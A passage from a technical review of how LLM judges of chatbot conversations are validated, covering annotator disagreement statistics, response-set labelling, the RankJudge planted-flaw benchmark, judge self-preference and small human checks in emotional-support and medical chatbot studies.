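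A stronger check would have several professional writers independently continue the same conversations. The similarity between their replies would show how much good replies differ and provide a human baseline for the models' scores.

The reasonableness rating avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the writer's turn. It is the closest of the three to the defect labels in other test sets, since the instructions list rudeness, irrelevance and an inappropriate tone as reasons to say no. However, people said yes to nearly everything except the random replies. The judges' correlations with this rating were between 0.00 and 0.13, but the judges were answering a different question and few replies were unreasonable.

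### What happens when five people disagree

The annotators often disagreed even about similarity. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33, and all five gave the same score to only about a quarter of the items. The scales may account for some of this. The model's solution to the problem about Janet could reasonably get a 2 or a 3, and ordinary kappa counts even a one-point difference as full disagreement.

Subasic and colleagues grouped items by how many annotators gave the most common score, then measured how often the judge gave the same score. The second column below shows the human agreement in each group.

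| Annotators who gave the most common score | Human agreement | Judge, 1 to 5 | Judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The judges did much better where people agreed. One reason is that disagreement makes the labels unclear, and no judge can reliably match a score that won by two votes out of five. Another is that people agreed most about the random replies and the paraphrases, which are easy for any measure to score. Even ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in the same order, had a correlation of 0.68 with content ratings when all annotators agreed, compared with 0.33 overall.

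The five-point judge's score rose with human agreement, but the gap between the judge and the annotators also widened, from 0.13 in the table's first row to 0.37 in the last.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found the same pattern in other kinds of data. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Five people had already labelled each pair. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

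| Items | Share of the data | Between annotators | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five annotators agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge appears to agree with people as well as they agree with one another. This result comes from the disputed items, where human agreement is low. On the clearest items, the judge agrees with people much less than they agree with one another.

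Elangovan and colleagues add a judge that labels at random to show how misleading disputed items can be. Suppose two people disagree about every item in a yes-or-no task, so their agreement is 0%. A random label always matches one of them, so the random judge agrees with each person about half the time and looks better than the humans.

But splitting the data by agreement is somewhat unfair to the judge. Human agreement in the top group is perfect only because the researchers selected items on which everyone agreed. Suppose each annotator independently gives the right answer 90% of the time. Five of them will agree on about 59% of yes-or-no items, and they will almost always be right. A sixth, equally accurate annotator would match them on only 90% of those items, so a judge with the same ability would seem to fall 10 points short of human performance. Researchers can avoid this by setting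 one annotator aside, grouping items by the others' agreement, and comparing the judge with the annotator they set aside.

### Majority votes and full distributions

The usual way to handle disagreement is a majority vote. This works well when the minority has made careless mistakes, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. But it treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one, so a judge that agrees with the two dissenting annotators is marked wrong.

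Keeping only the unanimous items gives cleaner labels but a smaller and easier test. In MEDAL, it would remove two thirds of the conversations that at least one of two annotators flagged for a lack of empathy, probably including many of the subtle cases. Reporting results for each level of agreement, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend, keeps those cases in the evaluation.

For subjective ratings, they also propose comparing the full spread of human and machine scores. The method groups items by their median human rating, *r*. Within each group, it calculates how often people gave each score, $P_r^h$, and how often the judge did, $P_r^m$. It then combines the groups:

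$$JS_b = \sum_r \frac{|B_r|}{n}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}KL(P_r^h \,\|\, Q_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P_r^m \,\|\, Q_r)\right]$$

$|B_r|$ is the number of items in the group, *n* is the total number of items, and $Q_r$ is the average of the two distributions. *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If people's ratings in a group are split evenly between 3 and 4 while the judge always gives a 3, that group's divergence is 0.31; it would be 0 if the judge's ratings were also split evenly.

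When Mistral Large 2, another 2024 model, rated the coherence of summaries, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with people's. The spread of its scores showed a problem that the correlation didn't. The model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while more than 24% of the summaries had a median human rating of 5. A judge that avoids the bottom of the scale is a poor choice for finding serious faults.

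Within a group, the divergence can be 0 even if a judge gives its 3s and 4s to entirely different items than people did. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend the divergence as a supplement to agreement on individual items.

### Letting annotators accept more than one answer

The methods so far assume that each annotator has one answer in mind. An annotator who thinks a reply could fairly be called either cold or neutral still has to pick one, and the dataset records that choice as if it were firm. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting a "response set" instead, in which the annotator marks every answer they consider reasonable.

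Forcing annotators to choose one answer loses information that no later calculation can recover. Suppose a large group of annotators must say whether each of two replies lacks empathy, and a quarter of those who would accept either answer choose "yes".

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who accept only "yes" | 30% | 40% |
| Annotators who accept only "no" | 30% | 60% |
| Annotators who accept both | 40% | 0% |
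| "Yes" answers when they must choose | 40% | 40% |
| Annotators who accept "yes" as reasonable | 70% | 40% |

The two replies look identical in the forced-choice data, and a majority vote finds that neither lacks empathy. Yet most annotators would also accept the answer that the first lacks empathy. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the available answers cover every possible set, for example by including a "maybe" for people who accept both answers.

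Forced choices can also make a good judge score poorly. If people choose "no" when in doubt and the judge chooses "yes", they will appear to disagree even when both would accept either answer. With response sets, researchers can compare the share of annotators who accept each answer with the probability that the judge accepts it, and average the squared differences.

The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the judge chosen by its agreement with forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets.

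A case study in the earlier version shows that using response sets doesn't guarantee choosing a good judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models from 2024 or earlier on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of people in that category would also accept "toxic". When they assumed 30%, agreement with the majority favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched people's decisions about whether to block a comment 55% of the time, while Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time. When they assumed 0%, Claude was the best judge, at 61%, but the comparison of squared differences favoured Mistral Small, which then matched people's decisions only 6% of the time. Developers therefore need to collect real response sets and test the judge on the decision it will make.

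Collecting more ratings can help more than changing the statistic. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other factor they varied. Adding a "maybe" option helped nearly as much, since one rating per item with that option worked as well as three without it.

Response sets are useful for disagreements about tone, where two careful readers can both be right. They wouldn't fix UPHELD's dependence on a single reference, because an annotator could accept several similarity scores but would still be comparing against only one writer's turn. They also don't help with faults that people overlook, since an annotator who misses a contradiction will mark "no defect" as the only reasonable answer.

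## RankJudge: testing judges with deliberately planted flaws

Annotators can't label a flaw they overlook, but researchers can write flaws into conversations themselves. They then know where each flaw is and what kind it is, and can produce as many examples of a rare flaw as they need. But a planted flaw may not turn out as intended, or may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make on their own.

### Earlier tests with damaged replies

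In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) damaged sound replies and conversations in 14 ways, such as substituting a random reply or making a speaker contradict themselves. They counted the damage as detected if the judge's score fell by more than a fixed margin. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT detected 73% of cases where the researchers had replaced lines in a conversation, but only 7.5% of self-contradictions. Llama 2 Chat 13B, a much smaller model, detected 7.5% of the replacements and 54% of the contradictions.

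These rates partly reflect how the researchers measured detection. They used the judge's engagement rating to test whether it detected self-contradiction, but a judge might notice a contradiction and still find the conversation engaging. They also tested only harmful changes, so a judge that lowered its score after any change would have appeared to detect every flaw.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included harmless edits for this reason. Its seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

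Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, compared corrupted replies directly with good ones. To corrupt a reply, they jumbled its words, repeated the previous message, put a label such as "teacher:" in front of the reply, or replaced it with a stock phrase. The judge passed if it scored the good reply higher.

One version of the GPT-4o judge (May 2024) gave a single score, while the other averaged the possible scores, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. On everyday conversations, the two agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.53. But when a speaker label was added, the single-score version failed 27% of the time and the averaging version 3%. The single-score version often gave both replies the same score, which counted as a failure.

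RankJudge, which Tang and colleagues published in May 2026, tests judges with planted flaws that a reader would miss when skimming. Current chatbots rarely make more obvious errors, such as jumbling their words or answering with a random sentence.

### How RankJudge builds a pair

Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, which may be a machine-learning paper, a biomedical study or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 writes all the messages, both the user's and the chatbot's. One conversation is meant to have no flaws, and the other a single flaw in one of the chatbot's replies.

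| Flaw | What the chatbot does | Pairs generated | Pairs in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | quietly changes a claim it made correctly earlier | 132 | 88 |
| Evasion | gives plausible detail but avoids the main question | 165 | 108 |
| Disorganized answer | buries the answer among less important points | 174 | 30 |
| Fabricated answer | invents an answer that the document doesn't contain | 180 | 104 |
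| Forgotten instruction | breaks a rule the user set earlier, such as which topics to skip | 147 | 79 |
| Missed clarification | guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking | 231 | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | says it can't tell, although the document has the answer | 171 | 140 |

RankJudge generates the sound and flawed conversations separately, from turn-by-turn plans. Copying a sound conversation and changing one reply would be simpler, but a judge could then find the flaw by looking for the only difference. RankJudge also creates an opportunity for the flaw in both conversations, so that a judge can't pick the flawed one from the user's questions alone. If the flaw is an invented answer, for instance, the user in both conversations asks something the document doesn't cover, and the chatbot in the sound one replies that it doesn't know.

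One pair concerns a paper on image generation, which describes markers that determine which parts of a system to update during training. The user asks whether the system learns these markers or sets them some other way. The flawed reply correctly explains how the system sets them, but then claims that the material doesn't specify whether they are included in backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network learns. The paper states that they aren't. The rest of the reply is accurate and helpful, so this failure to answer is easy to overlook.

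The judge receives the document, both conversations and definitions of the seven flaws. It must choose the better conversation, identify the flawed turn in the other one and name the flaw. It gets credit only if all three answers are right. With three turns per conversation, random guessing would succeed once in 42 attempts.

Under the strict rule, a judge gets no credit for making the right choice for the wrong reason. However, the instructions also state that the worse conversation contains exactly one problematic reply, whereas a judge monitoring a real chatbot doesn't know whether there are any.

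### From 1,200 pairs to 652

GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs, this time with access to the intended answers. Tang and colleagues then removed more pairs after seeing the judges' results.

| Step | What it removes | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence check | plans in which the flaw could not arise naturally | 6 | 1,194 |
| Adherence check | conversations that depart from the plan, or have the flaw in the wrong turn or more than one flaw | 163 | 1,031 |
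| Grounding check | pairs with factual claims outside the flawed turn that the document doesn't support | 210 | 821 |
| Unanimous results | pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong | 118 | 703 |
| Human audit | pairs that the researchers found ambiguous or wrongly labelled | 17 | 686 |
| Difficulty cut | the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs | 34 | 652 |

The adherence check rejected 130 of the 174 pairs in which one answer was meant to be disorganized, usually because GPT-5.5 found that answer clear enough. RankJudge therefore can't test flaws that are too subtle for GPT-5.5 to recognize when told where to look.

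The later steps may also hide weaknesses that the judges share. Pairs that every judge gets wrong don't help rank the judges, and Tang and colleagues suspect that many of these pairs are mislabelled. But if the labels are right, these pairs contain flaws that none of the judges can find. A test of subtle failures should report these pairs separately, after people have checked the labels.

These later steps removed the most pairs for missed clarification, the hardest flaw for the judges. They removed 75 of the 178 pairs that had passed the automated checks, compared with 5 of 145 for unnecessary refusal.

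### Rating judges and conversations on one scale

RankJudge rates judges with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each attempt counts as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if it gets all three answers right, and the pair wins otherwise. If $\theta_j$ is the strength of judge *j* and $\theta_q$ is the difficulty of pair *q*, then

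$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ is right about pair } q) = \frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j + \theta_q}$$

A computer finds the strengths and difficulties that best fit all the results. The researchers convert them to the Elo scale familiar from chess, using $R = 1500 + 400\log_{10}\theta$. In terms of these ratings, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ is right about pair } q) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_q - R_j)/400}}$$

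A judge has a 50% chance of judging a pair correctly if its rating equals the pair's. The chance rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, if the judge is rated 400 points higher than the pair, and falls to about 9% if it is rated 400 points lower.

When every judge sees every pair, this method ranks the judges in the same order as counting their correct answers. Its advantage is that it also works when judges see different pairs, because it accounts for each pair's difficulty. The ranking Tang and colleagues got from a random 10% of the results had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from the full results.

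A single rating can't show that a judge is good at spotting contradictions but poor at spotting evasion. It also isn't a detection rate, because a judge's chance of success depends on which pairs it sees. The rating would shift if the researchers changed the other judges or the pairs.

### Results for 21 judges

Tang and colleagues tested 21 models available in May 2026, seven of which are shown in the table. The last two columns are calculated from the ratings and the median difficulty of each flaw, which is 1525 for missed clarification and 849 for unnecessary refusal.

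| Judge | Rating, with 95% margin | Predicted success, missed clarification | Predicted success, unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 ± 80 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 ± 65 | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 ± 49 | 74% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 ± 47 | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 ± 43 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 ± 37 | 26% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 ± 45 | 1% | 38% |

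The best judges did very well, at least on the pairs that remained. A judge's price was not a reliable guide to its rank. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, came sixth at about a quarter of a cent per pair, less than a tenth of the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges ranked third to sixth were too close to separate.

#### Overuse of "evasion"

The weaker judges tended to label every flaw as evasion. The most extreme judge overused that label by 41.6 percentage points. The weakest judges underused "missed clarification" by about 15 points and "unnecessary refusal" by about 18. In the image-generation example, gpt-oss-20b picked the right conversation and the right turn, but it labeled the refusal as evasion and got no credit.

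That answer is defensible, since a chatbot that wrongly claims not to know something has also avoided the question. The strongest judges rarely confused the two labels, so the definitions are clear enough to apply. But a developer who only needs to find bad replies may not care which label a judge chooses. When Tang and colleagues ignored the label and refitted the ratings, the gaps between judges narrowed but their order hardly changed (Spearman correlation of 0.97).

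The same habit can help a weak judge. In a pair of conversations about the agricultural company Monsanto, the flaw really was evasion, and all 21 judges named it correctly. Thirteen, including gpt-oss-20b, got full credit. GPT-5.5, which had written the conversations, chose the flawed one as better.

#### Prompt changes that did not rescue Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh, well below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts. The first gave hints about flaws that are easy to confuse, the second required the judge to compare several possible labels before choosing, the third added decision rules, and the fourth had the judge answer five diagnostic questions first. None made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt.

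The researchers conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability and that developers should switch judges instead. But their own explanation points to how little Opus 4.7 reasoned. The model decides for itself how much to reason, and it averaged only 549 tokens (word fragments) per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers left every model's reasoning at the provider's default setting, so they didn't test whether Opus 4.7 would do better if made to reason longer. Four prompts for one model are also weak evidence for a general rule.

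### Choosing between two conversations or scoring one

Tang and colleagues also had the judges score each conversation in a sample of 100 pairs separately, from 1 to 10. They counted the higher-scoring conversation as the judge's choice and gave half credit for ties. The resulting ranking of judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from direct comparisons of the same pairs, so some judges were noticeably better at one task than the other.

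A judge comparing two conversations directly only has to decide which is worse, but a judge scoring them needs a consistent standard. If it gives every decent conversation an 8 or 9, its scores can show little difference between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones on average. For the three weakest judges, the gap was under 1 point.

The instructions may explain some of the difference between the rankings. The direct-comparison prompt stated that one conversation was flawed, whereas the scoring prompt allowed for a conversation with no flaws. The scoring version is therefore closer to how a developer would monitor a chatbot. Judges also had to state whether each conversation was flawed. The researchers could use these answers to calculate a false-alarm rate, but they report only the scores, and a large average gap in scores doesn't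 rule out frequent false alarms.

### When the judge also wrote the conversations

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and also ranked second as a judge. To find out whether writing them gave it an advantage, Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set from the same kinds of documents. Of 150 pairs, 131 passed the checks, and the judges' results differed on 107.

| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations | Rank when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them |
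|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. This makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead fairly secure, since it wrote neither set. The second set is small, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but both models that wrote the conversations did much better on their own. Opus 4.7's rise to third also makes it less likely that its poor result in the main test reflects a fixed limit on its ability.

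Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the term usually means that a judge favours its own answer over another model's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for example, eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did.

Part of that kind of preference can be legitimate, because a strong model's answers may be better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. Writing style may also contribute. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models assessed sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognize. The preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had made each selection, but returned when the researchers labelled a selection as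 the judge's own, even if the label was false.

In RankJudge, the same model wrote both conversations in a pair, so a judge could not gain by favouring its own text. Any advantage a model has in judging conversations it wrote more likely comes from recognizing its own idea of a flaw. If GPT-5.5 has a particular idea of evasion, it will write evasive replies that fit that idea and later label them correctly. A judge with a different but equally reasonable idea would lose credit. Having several models write the conversations would spread this advantage among them, and leaving those models out of the ranking would remove it.

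### The human audit

Tang and colleagues checked 120 of the 703 pairs on which the judges' results differed and found that 17 (14%) were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Eleven of these involved missed clarification. A random sample of 120 would contain about 23 pairs of that type, so nearly half of those pairs may have been problematic. Whether a question is ambiguous enough to require clarification is often a matter of opinion, which may be why this flaw seemed so hard to detect.

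The researchers removed the 17 pairs but did not check the other 583. If 14% of those were also problematic, there would be about 80, and cutting the 34 hardest pairs would remove fewer than half of them.

This estimate is uncertain because the paper's main text describes the sample as uniformly random, but its appendix describes annotators reviewing pairs already suspected of being noisy. If the appendix is right, the true error rate is probably lower than 14%.

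The audit was also not blind. The researchers did it themselves and could see the intended answer and every judge's response. Each person checked a separate group of 20 pairs, so the audit could not measure how often two auditors would agree. It is also unclear whether people could find the flaws without being told where they were, so RankJudge has no human baseline like the ones used for test sets with human labels.

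The auditors were instructed to start with pairs that most judges had missed and to skim those where the judges agreed with the intended answer. It is therefore less surprising that they found most of the problems among the hardest pairs. This concentration of problems was the main reason for cutting the top 5%.

Tang and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for the cut. They trained separate versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 pairs from each of three difficulty levels. The version trained on the easiest pairs scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest. Incorrect labels could explain this, but a small model may also learn more from clear examples than from subtle ones.

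The ranking hardly changes when the hardest 5% are put back in, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.997. But a stable ranking doesn't guarantee sound test items. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a study in which a length limit cut off some of the text one model generated, creating a false effect that survived four checks, including a larger sample and a replication. The researchers found the fault only when they read the items.

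### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws are most useful for failures that are too rare to study otherwise. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults overall, and a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%. But the grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. Among 587 unmodified records that the grader had accepted, a rule-based checker flagged only 9 with a similar omission, so the grader's failure would have been hard to measure from natural cases alone.

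However, a high score on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can locate errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on errors that models had made themselves. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The researchers argue that planted errors can still show which model is better, and Gemini 3 Pro did score higher on both kinds. But a developer who relied on the planted-error score would greatly overestimate how well the judge could find real errors.

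One reason is that an inserted error can clash with the text around it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that a model had planted in research papers and judged that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. RankJudge should have less of this problem because GPT-5.5 plans and writes the whole conversation to include the flaw.

The difficulty still depends on which model writes the flaws. In *FLAWS* (2025), another test based on research papers, models had more trouble identifying errors planted by GPT-5 than those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for false statements by language models, warns that artificial examples reflect the method used to create them. RankJudge's method produces an even split between sound and flawed conversations and limits each flawed conversation to one flaw, whereas a real chatbot may repeat itself, misread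 the user and give bad advice in the same conversation.

RankJudge's seven flaws do not include a lack of empathy or a lack of common sense, both of which are in MEDAL, its closest human-labelled counterpart. All of RankJudge's conversations are about documents, so the chatbot has few chances to be cold to someone in distress. A high RankJudge rating is therefore weak evidence that a judge would notice a dismissive reply.

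Researchers could plant such flaws. *EMPA* (2026) tests an empathy measure using replies made up of emotional platitudes, motivational slogans unrelated to the person's situation, or psychological jargon. A judge that mistakes warm words for support should rate these too highly. Obvious common-sense errors, like the bread-knife advice, may be easier to plant and confirm.

Checking the planted flaws would be harder than in RankJudge, because no reference document states how warm a reply to a grieving person should be. People, rather than a model, would have to confirm that the flawed replies seem cold and the sound ones don't, because the models that Kumar and colleagues tested agreed poorly with experts about which replies dismissed someone's emotions.

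## Small human checks in studies of support and health chatbots

Most researchers who use an LLM judge want to know whether a chatbot comforts people or helps students practise, and they check the judge itself on a small sample of their own conversations. This check can reveal that a judge is badly wrong, but it seldom shows whether the judge would detect a cold or harmful reply, because the sample may contain very few such replies.

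### Scores crowded at the top of the scale

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots use what they know about a person during months of emotional support. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played the user and also rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for memory, personalization and emotional support. People rated a sample of 30 dialogues from two versions of Mistral Small 3.1, an open model from 2025. One version received the user's full history, and the other retrieved the four most relevant past sessions.

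| Version of the chatbot | Exact matches between judge and people | Weighted kappa | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Retrieved sessions | 86.7% | 0.19 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o matched people's ratings more often on the second version, but kappa was much lower. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because people gave nearly all of those dialogues top marks. GPT-4o's scores were similarly high, averaging 4.90 for that version on all three qualities in the main test.

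When nearly all scores are the top score, a single dialogue can change kappa a lot. Suppose a person and a judge each give a 5 to 27 of 30 dialogues and a 4 to the other three. If only one of the 4s falls on the same dialogue, they agree on 26 dialogues (86.7%) and kappa is 0.26. If two do, kappa is 0.63. So neither a kappa of 0.19 nor 86.7% agreement on 30 such dialogues shows how good the judge is. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o still captures meaningful distinctions, but there were very few among the second version's dialogues.

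The sample would have covered much more of the scale if it had included the same Mistral model's conversations with no history, which averaged only 2.53 for emotional support. The researchers also report one kappa for the dialogues as a whole, which might not reveal that a judge assesses memory well but support poorly. The check leaves out the most suspicious scores, the average of 5.00 on every quality that GPT-4o as judge gave GPT-4o as chatbot when the chatbot had access to the user's history.

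*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) investigated near-perfect scores from an LLM judge. Several models each wrote 100 short Japanese dialogues in which someone responds to a person with a chronic illness. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) rated the dialogues from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Its averages for OpenAI's o3-pro (2025) ranged from 4.97 to 5. Three crowdworkers rated each of the same dialogues, and their averages ranged from 3.87 to 4.57.

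Gemini gave all 100 of o3-pro's dialogues a 5 for general empathy, harmlessness and sense of security. Pearson's formula divides by the spread of the judge's scores, which is zero here, so the correlation is undefined. The correlations for the other four qualities were between -0.04 and 0.16 and mean very little. Gemini's average of 4.99 for responding to the patient's specific emotion implies that it took one point off one dialogue, so the correlation of 0.16 for that quality depends only on how people rated that dialogue compared with the rest.

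Gemini failed only with the most fluent chatbot. It did much better on the three weaker models that people also rated, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.79. A team that had checked only those three would have reported that the judge was sound, which would have been true for dialogues that vary widely in quality.

The researchers read the dialogues where Gemini and the crowdworkers disagreed most. In these, o3-pro was polite and offered many constructive suggestions, but it sometimes pointed out the patient's mistake and said there was still time to fix it. The crowdworkers wanted the supporter to recognize the patient's distress, and felt that such advice could add to the pressure. The researchers suggest that a judge needs to be more capable than the model it rates. That is plausible, but they tried only one judge, so the disagreement could equally come from Gemini's scoring instructions.

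Stricter instructions can spread out a judge's scores. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge rated 57 conversations from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.49. Chacón Sartori then replaced each rating with five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked a safety question after a sign of crisis. The average fell to 7.14, and Claude Opus 4.7 overtook GPT-5.5 as the top-scoring chatbot. One of the largest drops, from 7.3 to 3.3, was for whether the chatbot avoided bringing up painful disclosures that the user had moved on from, but only three conversations tested this. More spread-out scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and nobody has yet compared the stricter scores with clinicians' ratings.

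### Annotators who barely agree

Chacón Sartori also ran a small check with two licensed psychologists, who chose the better of two conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The judge was a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with one psychologist in 76% of 21 comparisons and with the other in 60% of 15. The psychologists agreed with each other in only 47% of 17 comparisons.

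The judge therefore agreed with each psychologist more than the psychologists agreed with each other, which is the usual standard for a good result. But two people tossing coins would match about half the time, so this baseline is very easy to beat. The samples are also tiny, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 55% to 89% for the judge's better result and from 26% to 69% for the psychologists' agreement with each other. Chacón Sartori calls the evidence preliminary.

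*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The team built a simulated patient for medical students preparing for a practical exam, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to rate how natural, fluent and coherent the conversations were. Six people without medical training then rated four dialogues each, which gave 12 dialogues with two ratings each.

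The researchers measured agreement between the annotators with the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is near 1 when ratings of the same dialogue are much closer together than ratings of different dialogues, and around 0 when they are no closer.

| Quality | ICC between annotators | Pearson, judge and annotators' average | Spearman, judge and annotators' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
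| Fluency | -0.13 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | -0.04 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The correlation of 0.76 for coherence is statistically significant but hard to believe. If two annotators' ratings have nothing in common, their average is mostly noise, which a judge can match only by luck. With 12 dialogues, one extreme rating can also raise Pearson's correlation a lot. Spearman's correlation is less sensitive to extremes, and its 95% interval runs from about -0.2 to 0.8. Perhaps the annotators agreed more than the ICC suggests, since that figure is just as uncertain. The sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

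This leaves one of the study's results in doubt. GPT-4o-mini rated most of the generated dialogues as more fluent than recordings of real students, with averages of 4.35 for dialogues by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.79 for the recordings. Bonzi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favor text written by language models. Testing that would require enough human ratings of both kinds of dialogue to show which kind people find more fluent.

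The judge did better with the exam's checklist, which lists things a student should do, such as asking about allergies. Across 67 recorded dialogues, the ICC between GPT-4o-mini and the human evaluators was 0.41. It was 0.85 for exams in which the student only had to talk to a patient and had no documents to interpret. This higher figure comes from a subset and needs repeating, but it is consistent with the Kumar study, where raters agreed most about behaviour they could point to in the text.

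### Good agreement on empathy, weaker agreement on ethics

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a larger check, in which the annotators agreed reasonably well. The researchers simulated users who grow more hostile as they defend something questionable, such as shoplifting, and had five chatbots respond. GPT-4o rated the chatbots from 1 to 10 on four qualities. Three graduate-level researchers from outside the project then rated 70 of the dialogues under the same instructions.

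The ICCs of 0.68 to 0.72 look high partly because they describe the average of three people's ratings, which is steadier than one person's. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of an average of *k* ratings, $r_k$, to that of a single rating:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}$$

For empathy, $r_3$ is 0.72, so $r_1$ is 0.72/(3 - 1.44), or 0.46. A fourth annotator as reliable as these three should correlate with their average at about $\sqrt{r_1 r_3}$, or 0.58, which is a rough human baseline for the judge.

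| Quality | ICC, average of three annotators | Expected for a fourth annotator | GPT-4o (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o did about as well as another annotator on empathy and tone, and probably worse on the other two. Even with 70 dialogues, the figures are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 0.49 to 0.77 for empathy and 0.11 to 0.53 for ethical guidance.

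Deng and colleagues attribute the weak result for ethical guidance to lower agreement among people on ethical questions. Their figures don't support this, because the annotators agreed slightly more about ethical guidance than about tone. The weak result more likely comes from how GPT-4o applied the criteria.

The good result for empathy may also overstate how well a judge can rate it, because one of the five chatbots, Cosmo-3B, scored far below the rest. Its average empathy score was 4.2, while the others scored between 6.4 and 7.4. A judge can get part of its correlation just by recognizing Cosmo-3B's replies and scoring them low.

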